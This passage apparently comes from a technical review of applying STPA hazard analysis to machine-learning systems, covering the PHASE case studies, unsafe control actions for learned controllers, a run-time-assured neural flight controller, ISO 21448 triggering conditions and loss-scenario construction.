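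Faster retraining would only partly solve the problem. Six of the errors happened before the product owner knew about the change, and the other eight happened because the network stayed in service during the repair. The product owner could have withdrawn it on 31 October and asked drivers to check the doorways themselves, which would have needed no new data. If drivers' reports had arrived daily instead of monthly, the withdrawal could have followed the first or second error. The unsafe control action is therefore the product owner keeping the network in service after the lighting has changed. The resulting requirements are that the station owner announces such changes, drivers' reports arrive quickly, and someone has the authority to withdraw the network at short notice.

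Corrections in fast loops can also hide problems from the controllers in slow ones. If a driver reopens the doors in time to prevent an injury but nobody records the override, the product owner sees a month without complaints and takes it as evidence that the network works. Successful overrides belong in the feedback to the product owner, just as airlines collect reports of near misses.

Dobbe distinguishes a controller's moment-to-moment feedback from three slower kinds: audits, investigations of accidents and anomalies, and reporting systems. The slower kinds provide evidence for changing the design, the safety constraints or people's responsibilities. But staff may behave differently when they expect an audit, and they may stop reporting problems if nothing happens afterwards or if they fear that someone will use their reports against them.

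### Three systems and nine diagrams

The most detailed attempt to draw development and use together is by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. Dobbe is also a co-author of the Avola study, so neither is an independent test of his argument. Rismani and colleagues analysed three systems, which they chose because the models and the users' roles differed:

- a linear regression model from a Dutch hospital that estimates whether a pre-term infant is developing late-onset sepsis, a severe infection, before clinicians suspect it;
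- a reinforcement learning algorithm, under development in Canada, that would set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose;
- text-to-image tools, which generate pictures from written prompts and which some artists use for storyboards, the sketches that plan a video.

The sources of information differed for each system. For the sepsis model, the main source was a published paper about the project, supplemented by conversations with people who had built the model. For the insulin system, the lead author worked with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom was developing such algorithms. The main text describes monthly meetings over eight months, while the supplement describes biweekly meetings from February to August 2023. For the image tools, the lead author held eight interviews and a 15-person workshop with people who build these models and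 artists who use them. The lead author then led the STPA and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the results.

Each system received three diagrams, which divide roughly into preparation, design and use.

| System | Part analysed | Main controllers | Unsafe control actions found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Data collection and processing | Data teams, hospital database manager | 9 | The team selects unsuitable clinical variables |
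| | Model development | Data scientist or development team | 12 | The team tunes the model towards the wrong clinical goal |
| | Clinical use | Physician; warning system if its use is compulsory | 12 | The physician orders a blood test too late |
| Insulin dosing | Operation of the pump | Learning algorithm, pump, glucose monitor | 17 | The algorithm sets too large a dose |
| | Design of the algorithm | Developer | No total given | The developer writes an unsuitable reward function |
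| | Patient care | Physician, caregiver, artificial pancreas | No total given | The physician prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient |
| Image tools | Training data | Responsible AI team, product team, data filter | 22 | The responsible AI team sends its requirements too late |
| | Integration into a product | The same two teams, image model, two filters | 16 | The product team sets an unsuitable filter threshold |
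| | Use for a storyboard | Client, filmmaker, viewer, image tool | 9 | The client gives the filmmaker vague goals |

The totals depend on how many control actions the lead author chose to examine, so they do not measure how dangerous the systems are. For the image tools' training data, for instance, the analysis covers four of the six control actions in the diagram.

In the sepsis case, the data diagram revealed a hazard that testing the finished model could easily miss. The training set may contain features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis, such as traces of extra tests. A model can then learn to recognise the physician's suspicion instead of the infection. It would score well on old records but be of little use on the ward, where it is meant to give a warning before anyone suspects sepsis.

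The linear model is easier to interpret than the other two, and the main adaptation concerned its place in the hierarchy. Rismani and colleagues drew the clinical diagram in two ways. When physicians can choose whether to use the model's alarm, they are at the top and the alarm is feedback. When the hospital makes the model compulsory, the model moves above the physicians and its alarm becomes a control action. The diagrams show the change in who decides, but the second omits the managers who made the rule. If the managers were at the top, the analyst could also see who should relax the rule after a series of false alarms.

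The insulin case shows how much the findings depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. In the diagram of the working pump, the unsafe control actions mostly concern too much or too little insulin, and Rismani and colleagues found none directly related to social or ethical risks. Diagramming the design stage led them to ask whom the developer's training environment represents. If it excludes data from under-represented groups, the algorithm may set poor doses for patients in those groups. An analyst who had diagrammed only the working pump would have identified the wrong dose but not why some patients were more likely to receive it.

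Reinforcement learning needed a separate operational boundary because the algorithm decides the dose during use. It also brought the reward function and the simulated patients into the safety analysis. If the policy keeps adapting, the analyst has to revisit the diagram later. The pump diagram has no direct feedback from the patient to the pump or the algorithm. A patient who feels unwell therefore has no fast way to signal either one in this diagram, although the patient care diagram includes caregivers who could intervene.

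Text-to-image tools required the largest changes. People who worked on them reported that they could do little to interpret or directly control how the model generated an image. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew boundaries around earlier decisions about data and filters, and around later decisions about prompts and publication. They analysed one filmmaker producing one video for a client and rejected "use of the tool" as a boundary, because people can use the tool for almost anything and the analyst could not say which hazards anyone controlled.

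Many of the problems found in the image tools were failures of coordination. The responsible AI team, which sets the ethical and legal requirements for the data, may have too many reviews to do and deliver its requirements after the product team has started work. The product team may then use filter settings from an earlier product. Once the tool is running, the product team may get no feedback from the filter that checks finished images, so it doesn't know what the filter is blocking. These problems can all occur without a fault in the image model, so testing that model alone would not reveal them.

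The same flexibility can make the terms too broad. In the storyboard diagram, the finished video is a controller and "send a message" is a control action, although a video has no authority over its viewer. Calling the message a control action helped the researchers consider misleading or unclear images, but it makes the diagram a less reliable guide to who is in charge.

### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They wrote it for product managers and machine learning engineers, who often find STPA's terms difficult. They tried an early version on graduate students and in workshops, and used the feedback to revise it.

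PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA and adds advice on what to include and how much. The analyst derives losses from what stakeholders value, usually listing four to six losses and never more than ten. These cover safety, performance and *sociotechnical harms*, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Two to six hazards are enough to start with, and three or four controllers and controlled processes are enough for the first diagram. An analyst can typically find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action.

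The guideline's running example is COMPAS, a program that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. In one case, the judge enters incorrect information. The loss scenarios are that the judge does not know what data the program needs, and that the program returns a score without any indication of data quality. Improving the statistical model would not fix either problem. The guideline does not extend to writing detailed safety requirements, but it describes the forms they could take, from removing a feature in the data to a regulatory check.

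Rismani and colleagues report that the search for unsafe control actions needed little modification. The unsafe control actions in their cases fell into three groups: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination. They add a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than people change the safeguards. Ordinary software also changes after release, and CAST already includes examining changes over time, so their description of this class as unique to AI is too strong. Learned models do differ in that retraining can produce a new ability that nobody specified, so the safety team may have no design document showing that its assumptions are out of date.

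The PHASE paper claims that the method lets analysts study hazards that arise between components, brings social causes and harms into the analysis, links each harm to the people who could prevent it, and helps analysts follow hazards as a system changes.

The cases support the first two reasonably well. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a physician misunderstands its alarm, and the late requirements for the image tools come from workload and deadlines. An analyst can also trace failures to responsible people on paper, by separating a misdiagnosis caused by missing data from one caused by a badly trained model or a confused physician. After a real misdiagnosis, though, a hospital would need records to know which had occurred.

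The claim about following hazards over time has the least evidence. The sepsis model was running in the background without clinicians using it for diagnosis, the insulin algorithm was still at the research stage, and the image analysis covered image tools in general. Rismani and colleagues explain where an analyst could record a change on the diagram, but they did not follow any of the three systems through an update to see whether the analysis caught a new hazard. They acknowledge other limits, including the small number of cases and the difficulty of representing joint decisions and social influence as commands and feedback.

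### Who decides what counts as a loss

Everyone involved in aviation agrees that a crash is a loss, but people agree much less about whether it is a loss when an image generator blocks harmless prompts, or when a welfare program saves staff time while making decisions harder to challenge. If an analysis starts from the wrong list of losses, it will protect the wrong things even if every later step is done carefully.

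Rismani and colleagues' main answer is that PHASE requires a written list at the start, so other people can see what is missing and object. They recommend drawing on published classifications of harm, legal requirements and research with affected communities, and suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare results. They accept that none of this can force an analyst to be thorough, and that analysts' values will affect the outcome.

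Their image case shows how easily something important can be left out. They derived six losses from the values of artists, software engineers and responsible AI practitioners: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. According to the supplement, the analysis uncovered the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, yet none of the six losses covers harm to the person pictured. The hazard "system generates an unsafe image" is linked instead to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. The researchers' own review did not close this gap, but a reader can notice it because the list is explicit, which supports the argument for writing the losses down.

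Even a complete list does not settle how to trade one loss against another. Suppose a filter gives each image a score $p$, an accurate estimate of the probability that it is harmful. Let $a$ be the cost of blocking a harmless image and $b$ the cost of showing a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If an artist thinks that showing a harmful image is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block anything with a score above 0.2. If the company's lawyers think it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01. Both sides accept the score, so better measurements of the filter's accuracy cannot resolve their disagreement about how bad each error is. PHASE would identify "sets an unsuitable threshold" as an unsafe control action, but it would not give the product team a suitable threshold.

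Dobbe recognises that a safety method can reinforce existing power, and he argues that vulnerable people should have a say. De Troya and colleagues tried a version of this with Avola. They held mapping workshops with two municipal employees, two ombudsman staff (who mediate between residents and the city) and two people from civil society organisations. Each participant marked up a printed diagram, and the researchers combined the results.

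Participants' additions depended on their work. The municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software. The civil society participants added other routes for complaints, such as the courts and the data protection authority, and asked who had taken part in the risk assessments. The ombudsman staff added the least. One said their work concerned "the human interest", a completely different way of thinking from the diagram, and another said the conversation between citizen and caseworker was the diagram's only human connection. Their objection is harder to address than a missing box, because it is about whether boxes and arrows can represent what matters to someone who has lost their income.

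Wider participation made the control structure more complete, but the participants worked only on that part of the STPA. The researchers used their contributions to write the rest, including the losses. No benefit claimants took part, and the ombudsman and civil society staff spoke from their experience of representing them. The losses in the published table are denial of benefits, deteriorating performance and the inability to contest a decision. A city treasurer might have added payments to people not entitled to them, and a claimant might have added the weeks without money during an appeal.

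## Identifying unsafe control actions when behaviour is learned

The code of a hand-written train door controller helps an analyst find the contexts that make an action unsafe. Suppose its rule for "open" uses three yes-or-no variables: whether the train has stopped, whether it is level with the platform, and whether the crew has declared an emergency. An analyst can check all eight combinations in an afternoon. The colour of a passenger's coat can't affect the command, because no variable depends on it.

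A network that works from camera images has no such list, because nobody can write down every scene a camera might record. The network's output may change with the coat, the angle of the sun, a sticker on the glass, or some combination that nobody has photographed. If the analyst had to predict when the network would act, the analysis could not continue.

### Judging an action without predicting it

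In STPA, engineers can identify unsafe control actions without predicting what a learned controller will do. Thomas (2025) divides an unsafe control action into a source, a type, a control action and a context, and gives the example "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". This entry would stay the same if engineers replaced the program with a neural network, because shifting into park in a moving vehicle is dangerous however the computer chooses its commands.

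To identify unsafe control actions, the analyst only needs to list the conditions that make an action unsafe, such as a passenger standing in the doorway. This list is fairly short because the analyst derives it from the hazards. The conditions that lead the network to take the action, such as a dark coat against a dark floor at dusk, could be listed indefinitely, but these are causes, which the analyst examines in the next step.

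In a Japanese note on STPA practice, 向山 (2025) explains that analysts list unsafe control actions because, if they thought up accidents directly from the control diagram, they would tend to examine it from a few favourite angles and leave large gaps. The note also lets analysts drop an entry that is logically possible but obviously can't happen, provided they record the reason. Dropping an entry is harder to justify for a learned component. A line of code might show that a door controller never commands "open" at speed, but nobody can show that by inspecting a network's weights. The entry has to stay unless something outside the network, such as a mechanical lock, rules it out.

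STPA assigns no probabilities, so an error that the network makes once in ten attempts gets a single entry, as does an error it makes once in ten million.

### The four types when the output is a number or a sentence

The four types of unsafe control action suit commands like "open", which a controller either gives or doesn't, but many learned controllers produce other kinds of output. The table applies the types to three invented systems: a network that sets a car's braking, a hospital program that raises an alert when a patient's risk score passes a threshold, and a language model that writes instructions for a nurse.

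| Type | Braking network | Hospital alert | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not provide the action | Brakes too weakly to stop before a pedestrian | The score stays below the threshold for an ill patient | The text never tells the nurse to fetch a doctor for a patient who needs one |
| Provides the action | Brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind | It calls the only nurse away from an ill patient to a healthy one | The text recommends a drug to which the patient is allergic |
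| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts to brake when the car is already too close to stop | The score passes the threshold after the patient's organs have begun to fail | The text puts the injection before the allergy check |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Releases the brakes when a sign briefly hides the pedestrian | The alert clears after one good reading, although the patient is still ill | Does not apply to a single message |

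The braking network shows why "given" and "not given" blur. It outputs a number many times a second, and zero is one of the numbers, so in a literal sense it fails to provide a command only when it crashes. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. Ignoring any delay, the smallest constant deceleration that stops the car in time is

$$a_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 25} = 4.5 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

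If the network commands 3 m/s² of braking, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 31 kilometres per hour. One analyst might classify this as braking not provided, and another as braking of the wrong strength. The category matters less than specifying the boundary between safe and unsafe commands. "Commands less than $v^2/2d$ when a pedestrian is at distance $d$" covers both no braking and braking at 3 m/s², and a tester can check it. "Does not command braking" would leave out the weak braking.

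Researchers classify wrong outputs in different ways. Qi and colleagues count "does not provide the correct action signal" as an action not provided, although a network that sends the wrong signal has provided one. They also add four subtypes under "provided" for learned systems (wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed), so a braking value that is too low could go in either category. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* instead uses a checklist of six problems: the action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. A separate entry for "incorrect" is convenient for language models, which nearly always produce some answer. The analyst still has to connect the error to a hazard, since a wrong date in a greeting may be harmless. Accurate outputs can also be dangerous, such as an alert that interrupts a nurse who is measuring out a dose.

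Graded outputs add a complication, because a person chooses the threshold for action. A score of 0.48 triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.45 but not if it is 0.5. The analyst therefore needs to show two control actions on the diagram, the manager setting the threshold and the program applying it. The image filter in the PHASE cases also had these two control actions.

Control actions are hardest to identify in free text. If the language model writes, "Continue to observe, and consider calling a doctor if the patient gets worse," it is unclear whether it has told the nurse to fetch a doctor. The analyst can define the action by its effect on the reader, so that a message counts as an instruction to fetch a doctor if a nurse who followed it would fetch one immediately. Reviewers can then apply the definition to a sample of messages, though they may disagree about some. An agent's tool calls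 are easier to classify because the agent either deletes a file or doesn't.

### An invented hospital alert

Suppose a hospital runs an alert model on the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a serious infection (all figures in this example are invented). The hospital requires a nurse to examine every patient the model flags, so the alert is a control action rather than advice. The model misses 10 of the infected patients, but staff notice 7 of them on ordinary rounds, early enough to treat them. The model also flags 190 patients who have no infection.

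| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert | 40 | 190 |
| Model raises no alert | 10, of whom staff catch 7 | 760 |

Suppose the hazard is that a patient with a serious infection is not treated while treatment still works well. All 10 misses are instances of the same unsafe control action, "does not alert when the patient has a serious infection". The 7 patients whom staff caught still count, because the definition assumes a worst-case environment, and on a bad night staff may not have time for the round. The hazard occurred in the other 3 cases. Whether any of those 3 patients dies depends on other factors, such as their age and general health.

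The 190 false alarms are harder to classify. Examining an uninfected patient leaves an infected one untreated only if the nurse was needed elsewhere. The unsafe control action is therefore "alerts for an uninfected patient while an infected patient is waiting for the same nurse". The hospital cannot tell from the total how often that happened, and would have to compare the time of each alert with the staffing on the ward. If each examination took ten minutes, the false alarms would use up nearly 32 hours of nursing time. If the list of losses included harm from unnecessary antibiotics, any false alarm that could lead to a prescription would also be unsafe.

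Some of the 40 correct alerts may belong on the list too. An alert that arrives six hours late counts as a success in the table, but it can leave the patient untreated for just as long as a miss.

The model's accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly, is (40 + 760) / 1,000, or 80%. A model that never raised an alert would score 95% and miss all 50 infected patients. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold, so that the model misses 20 infected patients and produces only 40 false alarms. Accuracy rises to 94%, but if staff still catch 70% of the misses, the hazard occurs 6 times instead of 3.

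But the nurses may catch more than that, because they now answer 70 alerts instead of 230 and have more time for their rounds. If they caught 17 of the 20 missed patients, the hazard would occur 3 times, as before. Accuracy and the number of misses are not enough to determine which threshold is safer, because that also depends on what the nurses do with the time they save.

### A neural network with a backup layer

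A detailed early case comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet, and it would have three layers of protection:

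- a *run time assurance* filter, which corrects any command from the network that would bring the wingman too close to the lead or take it outside the permitted airspace;
- an envelope protection monitor, which hands control to a human pilot if a quantity such as speed or angle of attack passes its limit;
- the safety pilot, who is on board throughout and can take over at any time.

The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

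$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

$u_{\text{des}}$ is the network's command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that the filter passes on, $x$ is the state of the aircraft, and each $BC_i$ is a safety condition. If the network's command meets every condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does. The conditions tighten as the aircraft approaches a limit. In a simplified example, suppose the wingman may close each second by at most a tenth of the distance it has to spare. When it has 200 feet to spare, it may close at up to 20 feet per second, so the filter would pass on a command to close at 15 feet per second. When it has 20 feet to spare, the filter would reduce the same command to 2 feet per second.

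Hobbs and colleagues drew the control structure at two levels. The upper level has the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft. The lower level shows the inside of the wingman. There, the network's command passes through the filter to a selector, which sends either that command or the pilot's to the airframe. Position reports return to the network, the filter, the monitor and the crew. As a result of the analysis, the team added signals to this diagram, including a status report from the network to the crew and a recording of the network's inputs and outputs.

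Hobbs and colleagues list each unsafe control action in a table beside a scenario and a requirement. They give no total, but the published tables contain 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 requirements. Of the 69, 42 concern messages from the lead aircraft to the wingman, and only four concern the output of the neural network. The team acknowledges that the requirements for the lead aircraft's messages become repetitive.

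| Unsafe control action by the network | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a command that would break a separation, control, airspace or aircraft limit | Training did not consider the safety constraints | Penalise such behaviour in training, use the filter during training, or both |
| It sends no command | The component has a fault | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| It sends no data to the recorder | The design is flawed or time runs out | Check the recorded data and the time available; alert the crew if recording fails |
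| It sends a command too early or too late | It is out of step with the filter and airframe | Synchronise the components |

In this table, "sends no command" means a technical fault, so every kind of bad flying falls into the first row. That row combines five hazards and mentions no flight condition, which makes it almost a restatement of the hazards. A tester could do more with an entry such as "commands a turn towards the lead when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart".

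The team could have written more specific entries using its four "soft" safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced. One is that the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. Another is that the wingman should stay out of the lead's jet wash, where a quick crossing may be harmless but lingering can cause a loss of control. The team used the constraints mainly to guide the network's training.

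The entries about the filter are more specific. Five unsafe control actions produced 16 requirements. In one scenario, a crew member switches the filter off and then on again when the wingman is already too close to the lead, so the interface must check for this and warn the crew first. In another, the filter sends a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots. If the filter cannot find a safe command, it must alert the pilot.

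Because of the filter, designers don't need a complete list of the situations in which the network flies badly. They define unsafe commands in terms of position and speed, and the filter corrects those commands whatever caused them. This works only when a program can calculate the hazard without the network. The hospital has no equivalent filter, because a formula that could identify the infected patients would make the alert model unnecessary. The filter also relies on the same position reports as the network, so one wrong report can cause both to fail. The safety pilot can check for such errors by looking out of the window.

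The study shows that analysts can use STPA to derive requirements for a system controlled by a neural network. Whether they found the right requirements is still unknown, because the study was done before any flight that could have exposed a missing requirement. It also leaves designers to decide later what rates of missed and unnecessary interventions by the filter are acceptable.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

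A car in a city has many more things to avoid than one lead aircraft, and it often relies on learned perception to find them. The relevant standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that come from gaps in a system's specification, limits in its performance, or foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, although ISO is reviewing it.

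*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains how the standard's terms relate. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness, such as a detector's poor performance in glare. A *triggering condition* is a set of circumstances that activates the weakness, such as low sun directly ahead. The detector then produces a wrong output, which contributes to *hazardous behaviour* by the vehicle, such as driving on towards a pedestrian. Triggering conditions therefore belong to the open-ended list of contexts, which analysts do not need when they use STPA to identify unsafe control actions.

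The standard's 2019 predecessor was already written on the assumption that this list would be incomplete. It sorted situations by whether they were known or unknown and safe or unsafe, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022). Engineers first discover unknown hazards and then reduce the known ones. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds that the framework explicitly allows for situations with no examples in the training data.

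STPA is one of several methods that ISO 21448 suggests for finding triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists others, including reviews of requirements, operating conditions, field experience and dependencies between functions.

Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, tested how well STPA does this. They analysed a self-driving car with no human driver ready to take over. Its control structure was generic, so the study covers automated driving in general rather than a particular neural network. They began with one hazard, the car coming too close to a pedestrian, and named two kinds of behaviour that would cause it: failing to brake to a standstill, and steering out of the lane towards someone.

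The team identified 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved human errors in remote driving and wrote 103 loss scenarios for the other 12. Of these, 55 were relevant to ISO 21448, while the rest mostly concerned broken hardware or communication failures. The team linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers.

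Low sun was one of the 18 triggering conditions. The unsafe control action is that the car brakes too late for a person in its path, and the loss scenario attributes this to wrong information from the perception system. The functional insufficiency is that the sensors are not robust enough against glare. STPA provided the structure for tracing the late braking to the wrong information, but Graubohm and colleagues had to add a fifth step to identify low sun as the triggering condition, because they found the usual instructions for loss scenarios too vague to produce a list of such conditions.

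The number 18 reflects the level of detail they chose. They treated rainfall as one condition, while the standard suggests separating several kinds of rain, snow, hail and fog. They considered this enough to test the method, but a manufacturer would need a longer list.

They also disagree with the example in the standard's annex, which treats unsafe control actions and hazardous behaviour as the same thing. In their view, hazardous behaviour is a movement of the car, while an unsafe control action is an error in what one controller sends to another part. The distinction matters because the analyst works backwards from the movements. If the list leaves out a movement, the analyst will also miss the control actions that would cause it and their triggers. Their own list may have such a gap, because a stationary car that sets off while someone is crossing in front of it fits neither of the two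 kinds of behaviour they named.

Some critics say STPA's lack of instructions turns the search for causes into random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that starting from specific unsafe control actions made their search systematic and less dependent on one expert's memory. They accept that they have no good way to check how thorough the result is, or whether the method would scale to a complete vehicle.

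### What testing adds to the list

Testing can find contexts that no analyst wrote down. Engineers can run a network on thousands of recorded or simulated scenes and look for what the failures have in common. Tests also show how often failures occur, which STPA does not. But testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and for this they need the unsafe control actions. In the hospital, a test that checked only whether an alert ever appeared would have passed the one that came six hours late.

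The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The 18 triggering conditions form 153 pairs and, if each condition is either present or absent, 262,144 combinations in total. A team could test every pair but would have to guess which of the larger combinations to test.

A clean test result also proves less than it might seem to. If a network makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

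$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rail company in the earlier example would need about 3 million door closings without an error to rule out a rate worse than one in a million. At 20,000 closings a day, that takes 150 days. A network that made exactly one error per million closings would have only a 1 in 20 chance of completing the trial without an error. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trial, so new platform lamps could invalidate it.

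Test data can also mislead engineers about which context causes the errors. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative example of a camera-based detector that misses 5.5% of objects. Weather affects both the light and the detector, so the detector appears to do better when objects are brightly lit, even though high brightness makes detection worse once the mix of weather is held constant. An engineer who relied on the apparent pattern might brighten every image, which would raise the miss rate to 5.66%. Adjusting the images towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

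The differences are small and the figures were not measured on a real car, but an engineer who looked only at the correlation would have made the system less safe. Gansch and colleagues argue that the methods ISO 21448 recommends, including STPA combined with statistics on triggering conditions, are often too abstract for AI or depend on assumptions that don't hold. They propose instead a diagram of causes and effects in which experts draw the arrows and the probabilities come from data. The diagram can separate the effect of weather from that of brightness only if an expert included weather in it.

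Some contexts will appear only after the system is in use, which is why ISO includes observation during operation in the standard. Suppose a car fails to brake for someone carrying a large mirror. Engineers would add the mirror to the triggering conditions, but the unsafe control action, not braking for a pedestrian, would already be in the analysis. If the car instead set off from a standstill towards a person crossing in front of it, engineers might have to add the unsafe control action as well.

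## Why a learned controller acts unsafely: building loss scenarios

A list of unsafe control actions identifies what the system must not do, but to prevent those actions, engineers also need to know why they would happen. In the fourth step of STPA, engineers write loss scenarios to explain this. When people wrote the controller's rules, engineers can find much of the explanation in the code.

Leveson and Thomas demonstrate this on an aircraft's automatic brakes. The unsafe control action is that the brake computer does not command braking while the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing. The computer may still register the aircraft as airborne, which is a flaw in its process model. Or it may treat an earlier brake command as successful when it was not, which is a flaw in its control algorithm. As with the train's door controller, an engineer can read the code and fix the flaw.

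The handbook also shows what counts as a complete scenario. It marks its first draft of the "still airborne" scenario as unfinished because the draft doesn't explain why the computer received no touchdown signal. The finished version adds possible reasons, such as wheels skimming over a wet runway or a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal.

### Two faults that produce the same command

A network that turns camera images directly into door commands has no separate variable or rule to read. The neural network in the formation flight test analysed by Hobbs and colleagues likewise maps observations to actions in one step. An earlier test, Have Raider, had used traditional control theory for the same kind of manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues write that in a traditional design, the process model might be a program that estimates the aircraft's state, with the control algorithm engineered separately.

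The analysis assumed a training method that uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the expected reward. The critic scores the situation but doesn't describe it, and the trained policy can fly the aircraft without it, so the critic is not a process model, though it may look like one.

A small calculation shows why testing the commands can't replace reading the code. Suppose a doorway network closes the doors whenever

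$$o \times w < 1,$$

where $o$ is its estimate of the odds that someone is in the doorway, and $w$ is the weight it gives to hitting a person relative to a needless delay. A passenger in a dark coat is standing in the doorway. If the network puts the odds at 1 to 100 and the weight is 50, the product is 0.5 and the doors close. If it puts the odds at 1 to 4 and the weight is 2, the product is again 0.5 and the doors close.

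In the first case, the network barely detects the passenger, and the developer should improve its training images. In the second, it estimates a 20% chance that someone is there, which should be enough to keep the doors open, but the weight is far too low, so the developer should change the training objective. If the second network's odds are 25 times the first's for every image, the two networks give identical commands in every situation, and the developer can't determine which fault to repair by testing the commands alone.

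The separation between the control algorithm and the process model has always been partly a convenience. Leveson and Thomas note that the constants in an ordinary industrial controller can act as an implicit process model, because they reflect assumptions about how quickly the process responds. But such a controller typically has three constants, and engineers know what each one does.

### What analysts examine instead

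An analyst can do part of the fourth step without looking inside the controller. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts scenarios into four classes by the inputs and outputs of each part of the control loop. The table applies them to the doors closing on a passenger.

| Class | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The image shows the passenger, and the network commands "close" |
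| Unsafe feedback | The passenger is in the doorway, but condensation on the lens hides her from the camera |
| Unsafe control path | The network does not command "close", but the motors receive an old "close" command that was waiting in a queue |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The motors receive no command, but a worn latch lets the doors slide shut |

An engineer can assign an incident to one of these classes by comparing the image, the network's output, the motor log and the position of the doors. For three of the classes, the engineer can then inspect the equipment involved in the usual way.

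If the network commanded "close" despite a clear image, the analyst has to ask why. Thomas's simplest method is to ask people who know the system, and he reports that the experts on one project supplied causes in under 15 minutes. A more rigorous method is to work through a general model of a controller, covering its responsibilities, decision rules, process model, interpretation of inputs, operating modes and other inputs. Thomas warns that identifying a flawed process model is usually not enough, because engineers must know how the flaw arises before they can prevent it.

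Analysts build loss scenarios for a neural network from its experts' descriptions of how they trained it, how they tested it and where it operates. The experts can't explain its behavior from decision rules, because nobody wrote any.

*Training data* gives some indication of what the network can recognise. If the data team filmed the doorways in July, few passengers would have been wearing dark coats. Images of dark coats are easy to count, but a low count only suggests that the network might miss passengers wearing them, because networks often cope with cases that are rare in their training data.

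The *training objective* shows how the developer wanted the network to weigh its errors. In the doorway calculation, the developer could compare the intended weight with the weights that would explain the command. This evidence is indirect because the trained network may behave as if the weight were different.

*Test coverage* helps explain why nobody noticed the problem before release. Rismani and colleagues found missing metrics and evaluations among the causes in the three AI systems they studied. A missing test belongs in the scenario for a different unsafe control action, the product owner's decision to release the network, because it does not make the doors close.

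*Operating conditions* are the circumstances in which the network has to work. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that their flights would be in daylight and good weather, with no nearby traffic except an aircraft taking photographs, and that the lead aircraft would keep close to a planned manoeuvre. The analyst can ask what the network would do if each assumption were false. Graubohm and colleagues found that STPA gives little guidance on such scenarios. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* proposes adding a specification of the intended behaviour.

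These facts can combine into a complete scenario. The data team filmed in July and recorded few dark coats. The evaluators took their test images from the same filming, so the network passed its tests. At dusk in November, a passenger in a black coat stands on a dark floor, and the network issues the "close" command even though she is visible in the image.

The developer can check each statement in this scenario, but the link between the July filming and the November command is still a hypothesis. To test it, the developer could add images of dark coats, retrain the network and show it the November scene. The developer should also retrain the network without the new images, because retraining alone can change the result. If the error disappears only when the new images are included, the explanation is much stronger. If the error remains in both versions, the objective becomes a more likely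 cause.

### A table of prompts for human overseers

People who oversee a trained model can't read its process model, so they have to form their own model of what the AI can do and how it will respond to instructions. Errors in the overseers' model are central to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which Steve Barrett and four co-authors wrote for the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce in December 2025.

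The analysis covers a single control loop during operation. A human controller acts on a process that contains an AI, through an actuator such as a software update or an emergency shutdown, and receives feedback through a sensor. The AI is therefore below the controller on the diagram. The analysis excludes networks that act as automated controllers, such as a driving policy, and AI tools that assist the human controller.

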